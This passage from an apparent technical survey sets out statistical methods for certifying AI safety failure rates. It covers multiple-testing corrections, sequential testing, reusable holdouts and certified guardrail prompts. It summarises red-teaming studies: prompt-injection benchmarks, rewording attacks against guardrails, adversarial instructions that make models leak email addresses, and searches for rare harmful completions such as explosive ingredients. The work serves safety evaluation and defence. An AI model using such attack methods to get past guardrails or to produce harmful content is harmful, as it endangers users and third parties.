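The number of decisive cases may be much higher in these problems. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that generally no limit below N can be set on this number in advance, and if all N cases are needed, the upper limit on p is 100%. The time needed to find the smallest sufficient subset can also grow exponentially with N, according to *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025). Garatti and Campi's 2023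 paper gives a method that needs less computation. It removes the satisfied cases one at a time and puts a case back if the solution changes. The remaining cases may not form the smallest subset, but their number still gives a valid, somewhat looser limit.

The theory doesn't cover ordinary neural network training, because it requires that adding a case the current solution already satisfies leaves the solution unchanged. Gradient training usually changes the weights a little for every example, including those the model already handles correctly. Even if the theory applied, nearly every example would count as decisive.

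### Discarding cases

One extreme case can force an overly restrictive solution, such as a filter that blocks many harmless answers to catch one unusual dangerous one. The designer may prefer to discard r of the sampled cases and solve the problem with the rest. An older theorem allows any method of choosing which cases to discard, as long as the final solution violates all of them. Its bound extends the binomial sum to i = r + d − 1 and multiplies it by C(r + d − 1, r) to account for this freedom.

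In *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2022) removed the multiplier for one way of discarding cases. The designer solves the problem, removes a batch of d cases that includes the ones determining the solution, and solves again. Each discarded case then counts the same as one more violation in an ordinary test. If the developer of the ten-weight filter discards one batch of ten, they need about 2,780 dangerous answers for ε = 1% and δ = 5%, compared with almost 5,000 under the older theorem. But the method works only in whole batches, so the developer can't discard just one or two outliers.

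### Checking another property after the design

A designer may also want to know how often the solution lacks a property that played no part in the optimisation. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) gives an upper limit on this frequency using only the original cases. The property can be any yes-or-no condition. The designer counts the support constraints, adds the number of other sampled cases in which the solution lacks the property, and puts the total into a formula almost identical to the wait-and-judge one.

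Their first example is a controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft whose physical parameters are uncertain. They optimised it on 2,000 random sets of parameters and found four support constraints. With an error level of one in ten million, the probability that a new aircraft violates the design constraint is at most 1.53%. Meeting that constraint guarantees a control cost of at most about 12.0, so they then tested how reliably the same controller keeps the cost below 9.6. It failed a sufficient condition for this in 71 of the 2,000 cases. Adding the four support constraints gives 75, which limits the probability of failing the condition to 6.94%.

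A test on 2,000 new cases with 71 failures would give a Clopper–Pearson limit of about 6.2% at the same error level. Reusing the old data therefore loses very little precision here and avoids collecting 2,000 new cases. This benefit depends on having few support constraints. The optimisation must also meet the conditions of the scenario approach, so the method cannot certify a new property of a language model from its training data.

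Designers can also use the result when the real goal is too difficult to optimise directly. In a second example, Carè and colleagues wanted a controller to stabilise a pendulum quickly and without too much oscillation. They optimised a simpler convex substitute, then checked the real requirement on the same 2,000 cases. Without collecting more data, they could tell that the probability of missing the requirement was between 5.07% and 13.56%, which was too high for a demanding application.

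### Fresh data or the same data

*Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) compared wait-and-judge with a fresh test for finding a region that contains almost all the states a simulated system might reach. Each method had 3,000 simulations and an error level of one in a billion. Wait-and-judge used all 3,000 to fit the region, while the fresh test used some to fit it and the rest to count violations.

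| System | Wait-and-judge limit | Fresh-test limit, best split | Fresh-test limit, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 3.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Quadrotor drone | 5.1% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The fresh test was also much faster, taking under a minute for the drone instead of 5.5 hours, because wait-and-judge had to solve the problem again after removing each case. Dietrich and colleagues tried nine splits, and picking the best is itself a selection on the data. By the union bound, this raises the error level to at most nine in a billion, so it hardly matters. Very uneven splits were useless, with limits all above 76% when only ten simulations were used for fitting or for testing.

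These problems were non-convex and their simulations took little compute, which favours a fresh test. For the ten-weight filter, though, the scenario approach saves data. The developer can use all 1,570 dangerous answers to choose the weights, and knows before starting that the limit on the miss rate will be 1%. Suppose they instead use half the answers to choose the weights and half to test the filter. If the problem is fully supported, a filter fitted to 785 answers misses 10/786 of dangerous answers on average, or 1.3%. Its miss rate is above 1% nearly three times out of four, and a valid test should usually reject a filter with a miss rate that high.

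*A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (Shang and You, 2019) derives bounds for convex problems that depend on both the number of support constraints and the number of violations in a fresh sample. In its aircraft-control examples, most of the information came from the support constraints when the fresh sample was small and from the test results when it was large.

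The scenario theorem gives no useful bound for the assistant itself, because the assistant has far more parameters than there are test prompts and its training process is not convex. The developer therefore still needs to test it on fresh prompts.

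## Many constraints, repeated tests and early stopping

A valid test with δ = 0.05 passes a bad model at most 5% of the time, but developers rarely run only one. They check many constraints, compare settings, retrain after a failure, extend a test that is going badly, and reuse prompts for the next version. These practices can make the overall claim wrong far more than 5% of the time, even if each test is valid by itself.

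### Many constraints

Suppose the developer has 100 constraints, covering doses, private data, weapons and so on, and publishes a 95% upper limit for each. The family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one of these limits is too low. For m independent tests that each err with probability δ, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives it as

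1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ.

With m = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 99.4%.

If m tests each have error level δ, the union bound limits the family-wise error rate to mδ, even when the tests share prompts and so are not independent. The Bonferroni correction therefore runs each test at level δ/m to keep the overall rate at or below δ. For 100 constraints and an overall δ of 5%, each test runs at 0.05%. For each test, ln(1/δ) rises from 3.0 to 7.6, so each constraint needs about 2.5 times as many clean tests. For ε = 0.1%, that is 7,598 prompts instead of 2,995. The same answers can serve for all 100 constraints if the grader checks each answer against every rule. With the original 3,000 clean prompts, each limit would be 0.25% instead of 0.10%.

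The correction isn't needed if the developer releases the assistant only when it passes all 100 tests. An assistant that breaks some rule too often would have to pass the test for that rule, which happens at most 5% of the time. The correction is needed if the assistant fails some tests and the developer still wants to make claims about the other rules. However, requiring the assistant to pass every test can block good models. A model that passes each test with probability 95% would pass 100 independent tests only 0.6% of the time.

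### Choosing a threshold

The same problem arises when a developer tests many settings of one system. Suppose a filter scores each draft answer for danger and blocks those above a cutoff. A higher cutoff lets through more useful answers but also more dangerous ones, so the developer wants the highest cutoff that keeps the violation probability at or below ε.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each cutoff, the hypothesis that its failure rate is above ε. For yes-or-no violations, the p-value is the probability that a system with a failure rate of ε would show no more violations than were observed. It is at most δ exactly when the Clopper–Pearson limit is at most ε. The method then applies any procedure that keeps the family-wise error rate at or below δ, and returns the cutoffs whose hypotheses were rejected. With confidence 1 − δ, every cutoff returned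 meets the tolerance. The developer can therefore choose among them using the same data, for instance by taking the one that blocks the fewest harmless answers.

Fixed-sequence testing often certifies more cutoffs than a Bonferroni correction does. The developer puts the cutoffs in order before seeing the test data, usually from the strictest to the most permissive, then tests each one at the full error level δ and stops at the first that fails. This needs no correction for multiple tests because the procedure can certify an unsafe cutoff only if the first truly unsafe cutoff in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

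With 3,000 prompts, ε = 0.2% and δ = 5%, a cutoff passes if it has no more than one violation. The developer can move down the sequence until a cutoff has two or more. If they applied Bonferroni to 50 cutoffs instead, even a cutoff with no violations would fail, because its p-value of 0.25% is above the 0.1% threshold for each test.

The order can't depend on the test data, because sorting the cutoffs by their observed failures would put the luckiest ones first. A poor order doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but if an early cutoff fails its test, the procedure stops before testing any good cutoffs that come later. As a compromise, Angelopoulos and colleagues allow the procedure to start from several points in the sequence, with δ divided equally among them.

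### Choosing a guardrail prompt

Some systems have no score on which to set a cutoff. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails in which a general-purpose language model reads an input and replies BLOCK or ALLOW. The developer can adjust only the system prompt that tells the model what to block. The aim is to let through as many harmless inputs as possible while missing at most a fraction ε of attacks. A violation is an attack that the guardrail allows, so p is the violation rate among attacks, not among all inputs.

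Jawad and colleagues split their data at random, using 20% to write prompts, 60% to certify them and 20% for a final check. Their simpler method, CPS, writes 20 prompts using only the first part. It then uses the second part to compute a Clopper–Pearson limit for each prompt, dividing an overall δ of 10% equally so that each prompt gets 0.5%. Among the prompts whose limit is within ε, it picks the one that allowed the most harmless inputs.

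The correction matters most in small datasets. Certification used 903 attacks from BIPIA, a collection of attacks hidden in outside text. At ε = 10%, CPS can certify a prompt that misses up to 67 of them (7.4%), whereas a prompt tested alone could miss up to 78. The smaller Deepset collection supplied 149 attacks, of which a prompt can miss only five (3.4%), compared with nine if it is tested alone.

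### Repeated attempts

Suppose the assistant fails its test, and the developer retrains it and tests it on 2,995 fresh prompts. If retraining leaves p unchanged, at or just above the tolerance of 0.1%, each attempt has a 5% chance of passing by luck. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Over twenty, it is 64%.

The remedy is again to divide δ among the attempts. For ten planned attempts, each gets 0.5% and requires 5,296 clean prompts. A developer who doesn't know how many attempts there will be can give attempt i an error level of 6δ/(π²i²), because these levels add up to δ even over infinitely many attempts. The first attempt then requires 3,492 clean prompts and the tenth 8,095.

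Outsiders can't make this correction if they hear only about the attempt that succeeded. Kaur compares safety evaluation to medicine, where early drug approvals relied on small trials with no observed harm as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide led to a requirement for trials that are large enough and registered in advance. A similar register for safety tests would let readers count the failed attempts too.

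### Early stopping

A fixed-sample bound assumes the number of prompts was chosen in advance. Suppose the developer plans for 2,995 prompts and no violations, but one appears, so they extend the test to 4,740 prompts, which allows one violation. After a second violation they extend it to about 6,290, and after a third to about 7,750, which allows three. Each plan is valid alone, but together they give an assistant with p = 0.1% four chances to pass, and its total chance of passing is about 11%.

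With no limit on extensions, an assistant exactly at the tolerance would be certain to pass eventually. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) show more generally, in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, that someone who keeps checking a p-value will eventually reject a true hypothesis. Stopping because the assistant has already failed is harmless, however. For example, stopping a zero-failure test at the first violation never passes an assistant that the full test would have rejected.

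Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets the tester check the results after every prompt. The tester picks the tolerance, say 0.1%, and a lower violation rate that a good model might achieve, say 0.01%. A running ratio starts at 1. Each result multiplies it by the probability of that result at the lower rate, divided by its probability at the tolerance. A clean answer multiplies the ratio by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and a violation multiplies it by 0.1. The assistant passes when the ratio reaches 1/δ, which is 20, and fails when it drops to a low value chosen beforehand.

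This ratio behaves like the gambler's money in the betting bounds described earlier. If p is at or above the tolerance, the ratio's expected value never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, the ratio then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An assistant with no violations passes after 3,327 prompts, and each violation adds about 2,560 to the number required. An assistant with p = 0.01% has a 72% chance of passing after the first 3,327 prompts, whereas the fixed plan that allows one violation takes 4,740.

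In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply Wald's test to claims that a model can't do something dangerous, using a one-sided test of whether the model succeeds less often than a safety threshold. They find that the sequential version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They also find that several widely cited evaluations have too few trials for the thresholds that their accompanying policy claims imply.

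Wald's test gives a verdict on one tolerance. A confidence sequence gives an upper limit after every prompt, and with probability 1 − δ all of these limits are correct at once. The tester can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derive several. Adapted to values between 0 and 1, one of their formulas gives a two-sided margin of

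0.85 √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ))/n).

The term ln ln(2n) accounts for the unlimited number of looks at the data, and it grows extremely slowly. After 3,000 prompts the margin is 3.8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a two-sided Hoeffding interval with n fixed in advance.

When violations are rare, the gambler who always stakes half the maximum does better. After 3,000 answers without a violation, that strategy gives a limit of 0.20%, which is valid at every stopping time by Ville's inequality. This is twice the fixed-sample limit of 0.10% because it allows testing to stop at any time.

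The same mathematics lets an auditor choose which cases to test as the results come in. Zhou and colleagues test the hypothesis that a model performs acceptably on every group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of the total. The auditor bets against whichever group looks weakest. They applied this method to a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without seeing their labels. In simulations, an auditor that already knew the failing group could detect the failure with 15 to 25 cases.

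A pass is much harder to interpret. In the simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed models that had a failing group, because they rarely sampled that group. The small numbers of cases are also enough only when failures are common. The threshold for the clinical notes was 83% accuracy, and no stopping rule would make 20 cases informative about a violation rate of 0.1%.

### Reused test sets

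Fresh prompts for every attempt are expensive, particularly if experts have to write or grade them, so developers reuse test sets. They keep the changes that improved the score and drop the others, so later models fit chance features of that sample even if they were never trained on the prompts. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points to competitions run by the company Kaggle, where entrants receive repeated scores on one test set before a final score on another. Comparing the scores on the two sets often reveals significant overfitting to the first.

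Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, measure the leak by how much the developer has learned. If all the feedback fits into k bits, the next model is one of at most 2ᵏ possibilities, and a union bound covers them all. Very sparse feedback therefore requires few extra prompts. If the developer learns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, every earlier result is "fail", so a fixed retraining procedure produces the same ten models whatever the prompts are. A single set of 5,296 prompts can then serve for all ten attempts, at δ/10 each. This no longer holds once the developer sees which prompts failed, because they could train the assistant on those prompts.

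Thresholdout, an algorithm from the same paper, gives richer feedback. It compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which reveals little about the held-out set. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. The use of noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for limiting any single example's influence on the output.

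The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. But with the constants in the theorem, guaranteeing a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 4 million examples, even for ten questions and a budget of one. A margin of 0.1 points takes about 10 billion. More generally, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can use n examples to answer more than roughly n² questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution and adapts to the answers.

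### Certified prompts from a reusable holdout

CRISP, the second method of Jawad and colleagues, needs a reusable holdout because it writes new guardrail prompts in response to earlier results. In each of up to 20 rounds, a language model rewrites one certified prompt to allow more harmless inputs and one uncertified prompt to catch more attacks. It sees examples only from the training data. The attacks reserved for certification affect the search only through Guess and Check, a procedure from *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), which works as follows in CRISP:

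1. Compute an upper limit on the missed-attack rate from the training data. If it is above ε, reject the prompt without consulting the held-out attacks.
2. Otherwise, compute the limit from the held-out attacks. If it is lower than the training limit, report the training limit, so that the search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. If the check fails, report a rounded held-out estimate plus a margin, and record a failure.

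The procedure divides δ among all possible sequences of reports. Each check makes later limits stricter, and each failure makes them stricter still, until the search has to stop.

The table gives results on the final BIPIA test data for two models acting as the guardrail. Each cell lists the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless inputs allowed.

| Model | Tolerance ε | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
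| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 6% / 84% | 2% / 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 12% / 86% | 11% / 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 25% / 88% | 20% / 86% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10% | none certified | 1% / 78% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | none certified | 14% / 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% |

Across BIPIA and Deepset, CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings and CPS in eight. Every certified prompt stayed within its tolerance on the test data. Unlike CPS, CRISP can keep searching when the first 20 prompts are all inadequate. CRISP can do worse when CPS does find a good prompt. With GPT-4o-mini at 10%, for example, CRISP blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

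Jawad and colleagues also repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of BIPIA. CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of them at ε = 20% and in all 50 at ε = 30%. No certified prompt exceeded its tolerance on the test data. Missed-attack rates averaged 9% and 15%, so the method is quite cautious. The splits all came from one pool of examples, which makes them weaker evidence than 50 new datasets would be.

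These tolerances are at least 100 times looser than the developer's 0.1%. Certifying one of 20 prompts at 0.1% with CPS and δ = 10% would take 5,296 attacks with no misses. The guarantee also covers only a single random attack, not an attacker who keeps trying. A separate trial reworded each of 30 attacks up to 100 times and counted an attack as successful if any version got through. No more than 7% succeeded against CRISP's strictest prompt, while 80% succeeded within 40 rewordings against a prompt from MIPROv2, an optimiser with no safety constraint.

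## Certified failure rates for language models

The developer's 3,000 prompts came from logged traffic, so D was the distribution of prompts users typed that month. Logs are little help with untried attacks or rare situations. For those, a tester has to define the distribution explicitly, for instance by writing a program that generates random prompts. The tester then puts the count of violations into the Clopper–Pearson formula as before.

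### Prompt distributions as programs

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) certifies whole conversations in this way. *Lumos*, a programming language for such tests, includes a version of the method. The tester builds a graph whose nodes are questions that invite harmful answers, and links two questions if a text-similarity measure rates them as close in meaning. Each run of the program picks a random question, then a random neighbour of it, then an unused neighbour of the second question. The tested model answers the three questions in order, with the conversation so far in its context. The run counts as a violation if a judging model finds any answer harmful.

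Each conversation gives one yes-or-no result, however many turns it has. The answers within a conversation influence each other, but separate conversations remain independent. The questions can also depend on earlier answers. In one version, the program moves its questions closer to the harmful goal after the model complies and further away after it refuses. To keep the samples i.i.d., Lumos starts every run from the same state and requires that outside tools keep no memory between runs and do not change. A supplier's update to the judging model partway through the test would violate this requirement.

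For the worst frontier model that Wang and colleagues tested, the certified lower limit reached 70%, meaning that, at the stated confidence, at least 70% of random conversations from that distribution contained a catastrophic answer.

Sampling whole conversations also avoids multiplying separate bounds for each turn, which weakens the guarantee as conversations get longer. If a model is known only to stay safe with probability at least 0.99 in each turn, whatever came before, the guaranteed probability that it stays safe for 50 turns is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to reduce this weakening by grouping similar conversation states and bounding the probability of moving between groups.

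Lumos also tested two small models that read images as well as text, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on simulated driving scenes. The program chose the objects and the weather, a simulator drew the scene, and the model answered a yes-or-no question about it. Each test used 200 scenes. At 95% confidence, the rate at which Qwen2-VL correctly said that a right turn was possible was between 78% and 88% in clear scenes but only between 3% and 10% in rainy ones.

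Lumos reports the rainy result as unsafe behaviour with a probability of at least 90%. But the road was always clear in this test, so every error was advice against a turn the car could have made. This is a serious fault in a driving assistant, but hardly dangerous. The braking test gives better evidence of danger, because a wrong answer there can mean driving into a barrier. In clear weather, Llava was right in only 19% to 30% of the braking scenes.

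### One answer or many per prompt

When a model's answers are random, a tester can collect 3,000 answers by sampling one answer to each of 3,000 prompts or ten answers to each of 300 prompts. Suppose the model always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. The first plan yields no failures 5% of the time. The second yields none 74% of the time, because failures appear only if the 300 prompts include a bad one. A tester who saw no failures under the second plan and treated the 3,000 answers as independent would report an upper limit of 0.10% on the joint violation probability, and this method would fail far more often than its δ of 5% allows.

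A valid analysis of the second plan treats each prompt as one trial, which fails if any of its ten answers fails. With no failures in 300 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.0%, ten times the limit for the plan with one answer per prompt.

Repeated answers to each prompt help show how violations are spread over prompts. To bound the rate for one prompt, the tester applies the usual formula to that prompt's answers alone. For example, showing that the rate is at most 10% takes 29 answers with no violations.

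Reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, add another source of randomness. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) drew 50 chains for each of ten coding prompts from one such model and examined the possible answers after each chain. For nine of the ten prompts, the probability that the answer contained insecure code was high after some chains and low after others.

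### Adding up branches

For a single prompt, a tester with access to the model's next-token probabilities can bound the violation rate without sampling error. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. All possible answers therefore form a tree, and the probability of reaching a branch is the product of the probabilities of the tokens leading to it.

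Suppose a search has found a set H of harmful branches, none of which is a continuation of another. The model can follow at most one of them in any one answer, so their probabilities add up without double counting. Let R be the set of branches that the search has not settled yet, and let μ(b) be the probability of branch b. The violation rate r(x) for prompt x then satisfies

sum of μ(b) over H ≤ r(x) ≤ sum of μ(b) over H and R.

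The lower limit is the failure rate if everything unsettled is harmless, and the upper limit is the rate if it is all harmful. Both limits hold with certainty, given the grader and the model's probabilities, so there is no δ.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that responds with a command when asked to list files. Any answer that deletes files, changes permissions or reads the password file is a violation. After eight runs of the model, the search has found harmless answers with a total probability of 0.58 and one deletion command with probability 0.09. The remaining 0.33 is not yet classified, so the violation rate is between 9% and 42%. If the grader can mark an answer as a violation as soon as a forbidden command appears, the lower limit rises to 17%.

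That shortcut works only if every continuation of a harmful beginning also counts as harmful. This is true when harm is defined by a list of banned words, but may not be when harm is judged by meaning, since an answer can name a dangerous dose and then warn against it.

### What BEAVER found

BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished branch. It stops when every unfinished branch has a probability below a chosen cutoff, or when it runs out of budget. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order reaches the cutoff with fewer model runs.

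The tests covered five open models and three tasks: completing a person's email address from the Enron corpus, continuing C or C++ code from just before an insecure line, and finishing a provocative sentence. Each task had 300 random prompts, which combined a request with instructions meant to undermine the model's safety training. Answers were at most 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. A prompt is "risky" if its violation rate is certainly above 10%, "safe" if the rate is certainly no higher than that, and undecided otherwise.

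| Model | Email addresses (risky / safe / undecided) | Insecure code (risky / safe / undecided) | Toxic text (risky / safe / undecided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
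| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each verdict is certain for its prompt, and the 300 prompts are a random sample, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to the count of risky prompts. For every model, with 95% confidence, at least 42% of the email prompts and at least 27% of the coding prompts are risky. For toxic text, the lower limits range from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma.

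The upper ends of these intervals could be too low because they are calculated by counting undecided prompts as not risky. For Qwen3-4B on code, the reported interval is 29% to 40%, but counting the undecided prompts as risky raises the upper limit to 86%.

The email results also show that violations can cluster in particular prompts. Qwen3-4B gives a listed address 48% of the time averaged over all 300 prompts, but this joint rate describes almost none of them individually. Of these prompts, 147 are certified safe, so the other 153 must leak an address at least 85% of the time on average.

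Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on toxic text as a sampling method with the same budget, and 1.2 times as many on code. Their sampling method adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers it draws, which gives a bound that holds with certainty but tightens slowly. An ordinary confidence bound would do much better. If 20 of 30 random answers to a prompt are toxic, the 95% lower limit on its violation rate is already about 50%, far above the 10% threshold. BEAVER's advantage over a confidence bound is that its verdicts are certain, so they use up none of the error level.

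### An average over ten addresses

Lumos runs BEAVER on random prompts and then applies the empirical Bernstein bound to the results. Its main finding is that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts, with 95% confidence. The 24% figure is the average of ten tests, one for each address requested, and each test used 50 random sets of adversarial instructions. The certified leak rate was at least 79% for three of the requests, and the tests did not establish any leak for the other seven.

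With 50 samples, the empirical Bernstein bound has a margin of at least 21 percentage points here, so the test could not certify a leak rate above 79%. To reach that limit, BEAVER must have found a leak rate of almost 100% for those three requests under every set of instructions. The certified rates were the same without the adversarial instructions, so the attack did not cause the leaks. The 95% confidence level applies to each test separately. For the average, a union bound over the ten leak limits, each with an error level of 2.5%, guarantees only 75% confidence.

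Lumos also graded one random answer per prompt and found that both Qwen and a small Llama model kept addresses private in 94% to 99% of cases. It attributes the difference from BEAVER's results to the models' default decoding settings, which exclude many unlikely answers, whereas BEAVER examined the full distribution. That explanation seems incomplete for Qwen, because leaks that have nearly all the probability in the full distribution should remain just as dominant when the settings remove unlikely answers. Different prompts or grading may also have contributed.

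### Searching for very rare answers

Extending the most probable branch first works well when violations are common. If harmful answers have a total probability of one in a million, the search may stop before it reaches any of them. Nazeri and colleagues therefore steer the search towards harmful text, using signals from the model's internal activity as well as the probability of each branch. The signals come with no guarantee, but they affect only which branches the search explores, so the lower limit remains valid even when poor steering makes it smaller.

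They compared this search with ordinary sampling on four individual prompts, with a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens each. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers in any of the reported runs, so its lower limits were all zero. The table gives results at temperature 1, with the search restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each step.

| Model and request | Clopper–Pearson interval | Lower limit from the tree |
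|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosive ingredients for an authorised user | 0 to 26% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama-3.2-3B, explosive ingredients for a bomb | 0 to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.2-3B, software for breaking into a network | 0 to 9.2% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Llama-3.2-3B, robbing a bank | 0 to 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

A violation with a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ would appear, on average, about once in every 50 trillion sampled answers. The search also returns the harmful answers, which a developer can use in further training.

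Nazeri and colleagues conclude from such answers that the model cannot be certified as safe. This follows only if the tolerance is zero, a standard almost no language model could meet. At temperature 1, without further restrictions, a model gives every token some probability, so practically any harmful text is possible, whether or not a search finds it. A lower limit on the failure rate shows that a model breaks a requirement only when the limit exceeds ε. The limits in the table are at least thousands of times smaller than the developer's 0.1%, so the true rates could be above or below that threshold.

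On 50 prompts per task, Wadhwa and colleagues found that BEAVER certified more prompts as risky than their own implementation of the steered search did. For toxic text from Gemma, for example, BEAVER certified 47 prompts and the steered search certified 20. But the comparison used a threshold of 10%, which favours a method that checks common answers first, so it provides little evidence about how the methods compare on the rare violations that the steered search was designed to find.

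### Why upper limits cost more

A single harmful branch can establish a lower limit, but an upper limit close to zero requires the search to settle almost all the probability, much of which is spread across a huge number of individually unlikely answers. For Qwen3-4B on code, a cutoff of 0.001 per branch left an average of 25% of the probability unsettled. Lowering the cutoff to 0.0001 took five times as many runs of the model and still left 15% unsettled. The number of branches also grows quickly with the length of the answer, and the developer's assistant writes hundreds of words rather than 32 tokens.

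Restricting the model's randomness makes verification easier. With a temperature of 0.7 and sampling limited to the more likely tokens, the number of undecided coding prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and the number of safe ones rose from 53 to 189. A developer who always uses such settings can verify the narrower distribution they produce, but the result doesn't carry over to an open model whose users can choose their own settings.

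Sampling can give a stronger guarantee about a whole distribution of prompts than BEAVER, with less computation. If BEAVER certified all 300 coding prompts as safe, the 95% upper limit on the share of prompts with a violation rate above 10% would be 1.0%. Sampling one answer to each of 3,000 prompts and finding no violations gives the same limit, because a share above 1.0% would push the joint violation rate, taken over random prompts and answers, above 0.1%. At 32 tokens per answer, this takes at most 96,000 runs of the model, while BEAVER needed about 340,000 for its 300 prompts. Sampling also limits the joint rate to 0.1%, whereas the 300 safe verdicts alone would limit it only to about 11%.

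Another way to get an upper limit is to change the system. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, add a second, smaller model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The main model proposes an answer y, and the system accepts it only if the main model's probability for y is at most 2ᵏᴺ times the small model's probability G(y), where N is the answer's length in tokens and k is a setting. After T rejected proposals, the system declines to answer. Each attempt can return y with probability at most 2ᵏᴺG(y), so for every possible prompt,

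Pr[the system returns y] ≤ T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(y).

The small model does not receive the prompt, so no jailbreak can raise this limit. But the limit applies to only one exact answer at a time. If there are a million ways to word a dangerous answer and each has a limit of one in a billion, the probability of producing any of them can still be as high as one in 1,000. Emde and colleagues consider it impractical to sum the limits over all forbidden answers, so they report the largest individual limit on a finite set of examples. A stricter k lowers the limits but makes the system reject more legitimate answers.

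### The scope of a certificate

BEAVER's coding distribution contains 4,096 prompts, built from 32 requests and nine invented personas. The requests come from a benchmark that has 486 for C and C++. The certified share of risky prompts, 46% for Llama-3.3-70B, therefore applies to those 4,096 prompts, and a different choice of requests or personas could change it considerably.

Sampling error is a minor concern compared with whether these prompts resemble real attacks. Wadhwa and colleagues needed about five seconds per coding prompt when they ran many at once, so they could have checked every prompt in the distribution in roughly five and a half hours. Doing so would have made the confidence level unnecessary but left the question of resemblance unanswered.

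A certified failure rate also applies only to failures as the grader defines them. In the email task, a violation is any answer that contains an address on a list of 3,294. The check doesn't distinguish addresses the model memorised from those it guessed from the person's name, which some of the addresses closely follow. The toxicity grader is a classifier that defines toxic text by a cutoff score of 0.5. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, moving the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201.

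## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

If an assistant answers a million queries a day and its violation probability p is one in a million, it produces one violation a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) starts from this arithmetic and cites the billions of queries people send to language models each day. At a billion queries, the same p means about 1,000 violations daily.

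The developer's 3,000 clean prompts can't show whether p is this low. An assistant with p = 10⁻⁴ completes 3,000 prompts without a violation 74% of the time, and one with p = 10⁻⁹ almost always does. The rule of three requires 3 million clean prompts for an upper limit of one in a million.

Measuring p takes even more prompts. The relative standard error of an ordinary estimate (its standard error divided by p) is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% requires n = 100/p, or 100 million prompts when p is one in a million. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) similarly need about 100,000 samples to reliably measure a 0.1% chance that a model reproduces a training passage almost word for word.

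Four kinds of method estimate the probabilities of such rare failures from far fewer runs than ordinary sampling needs. None of them can guarantee a tighter upper limit than ordinary sampling gives when it finds no failures, unless the tester assumes something about where or how failures occur.

### Importance sampling

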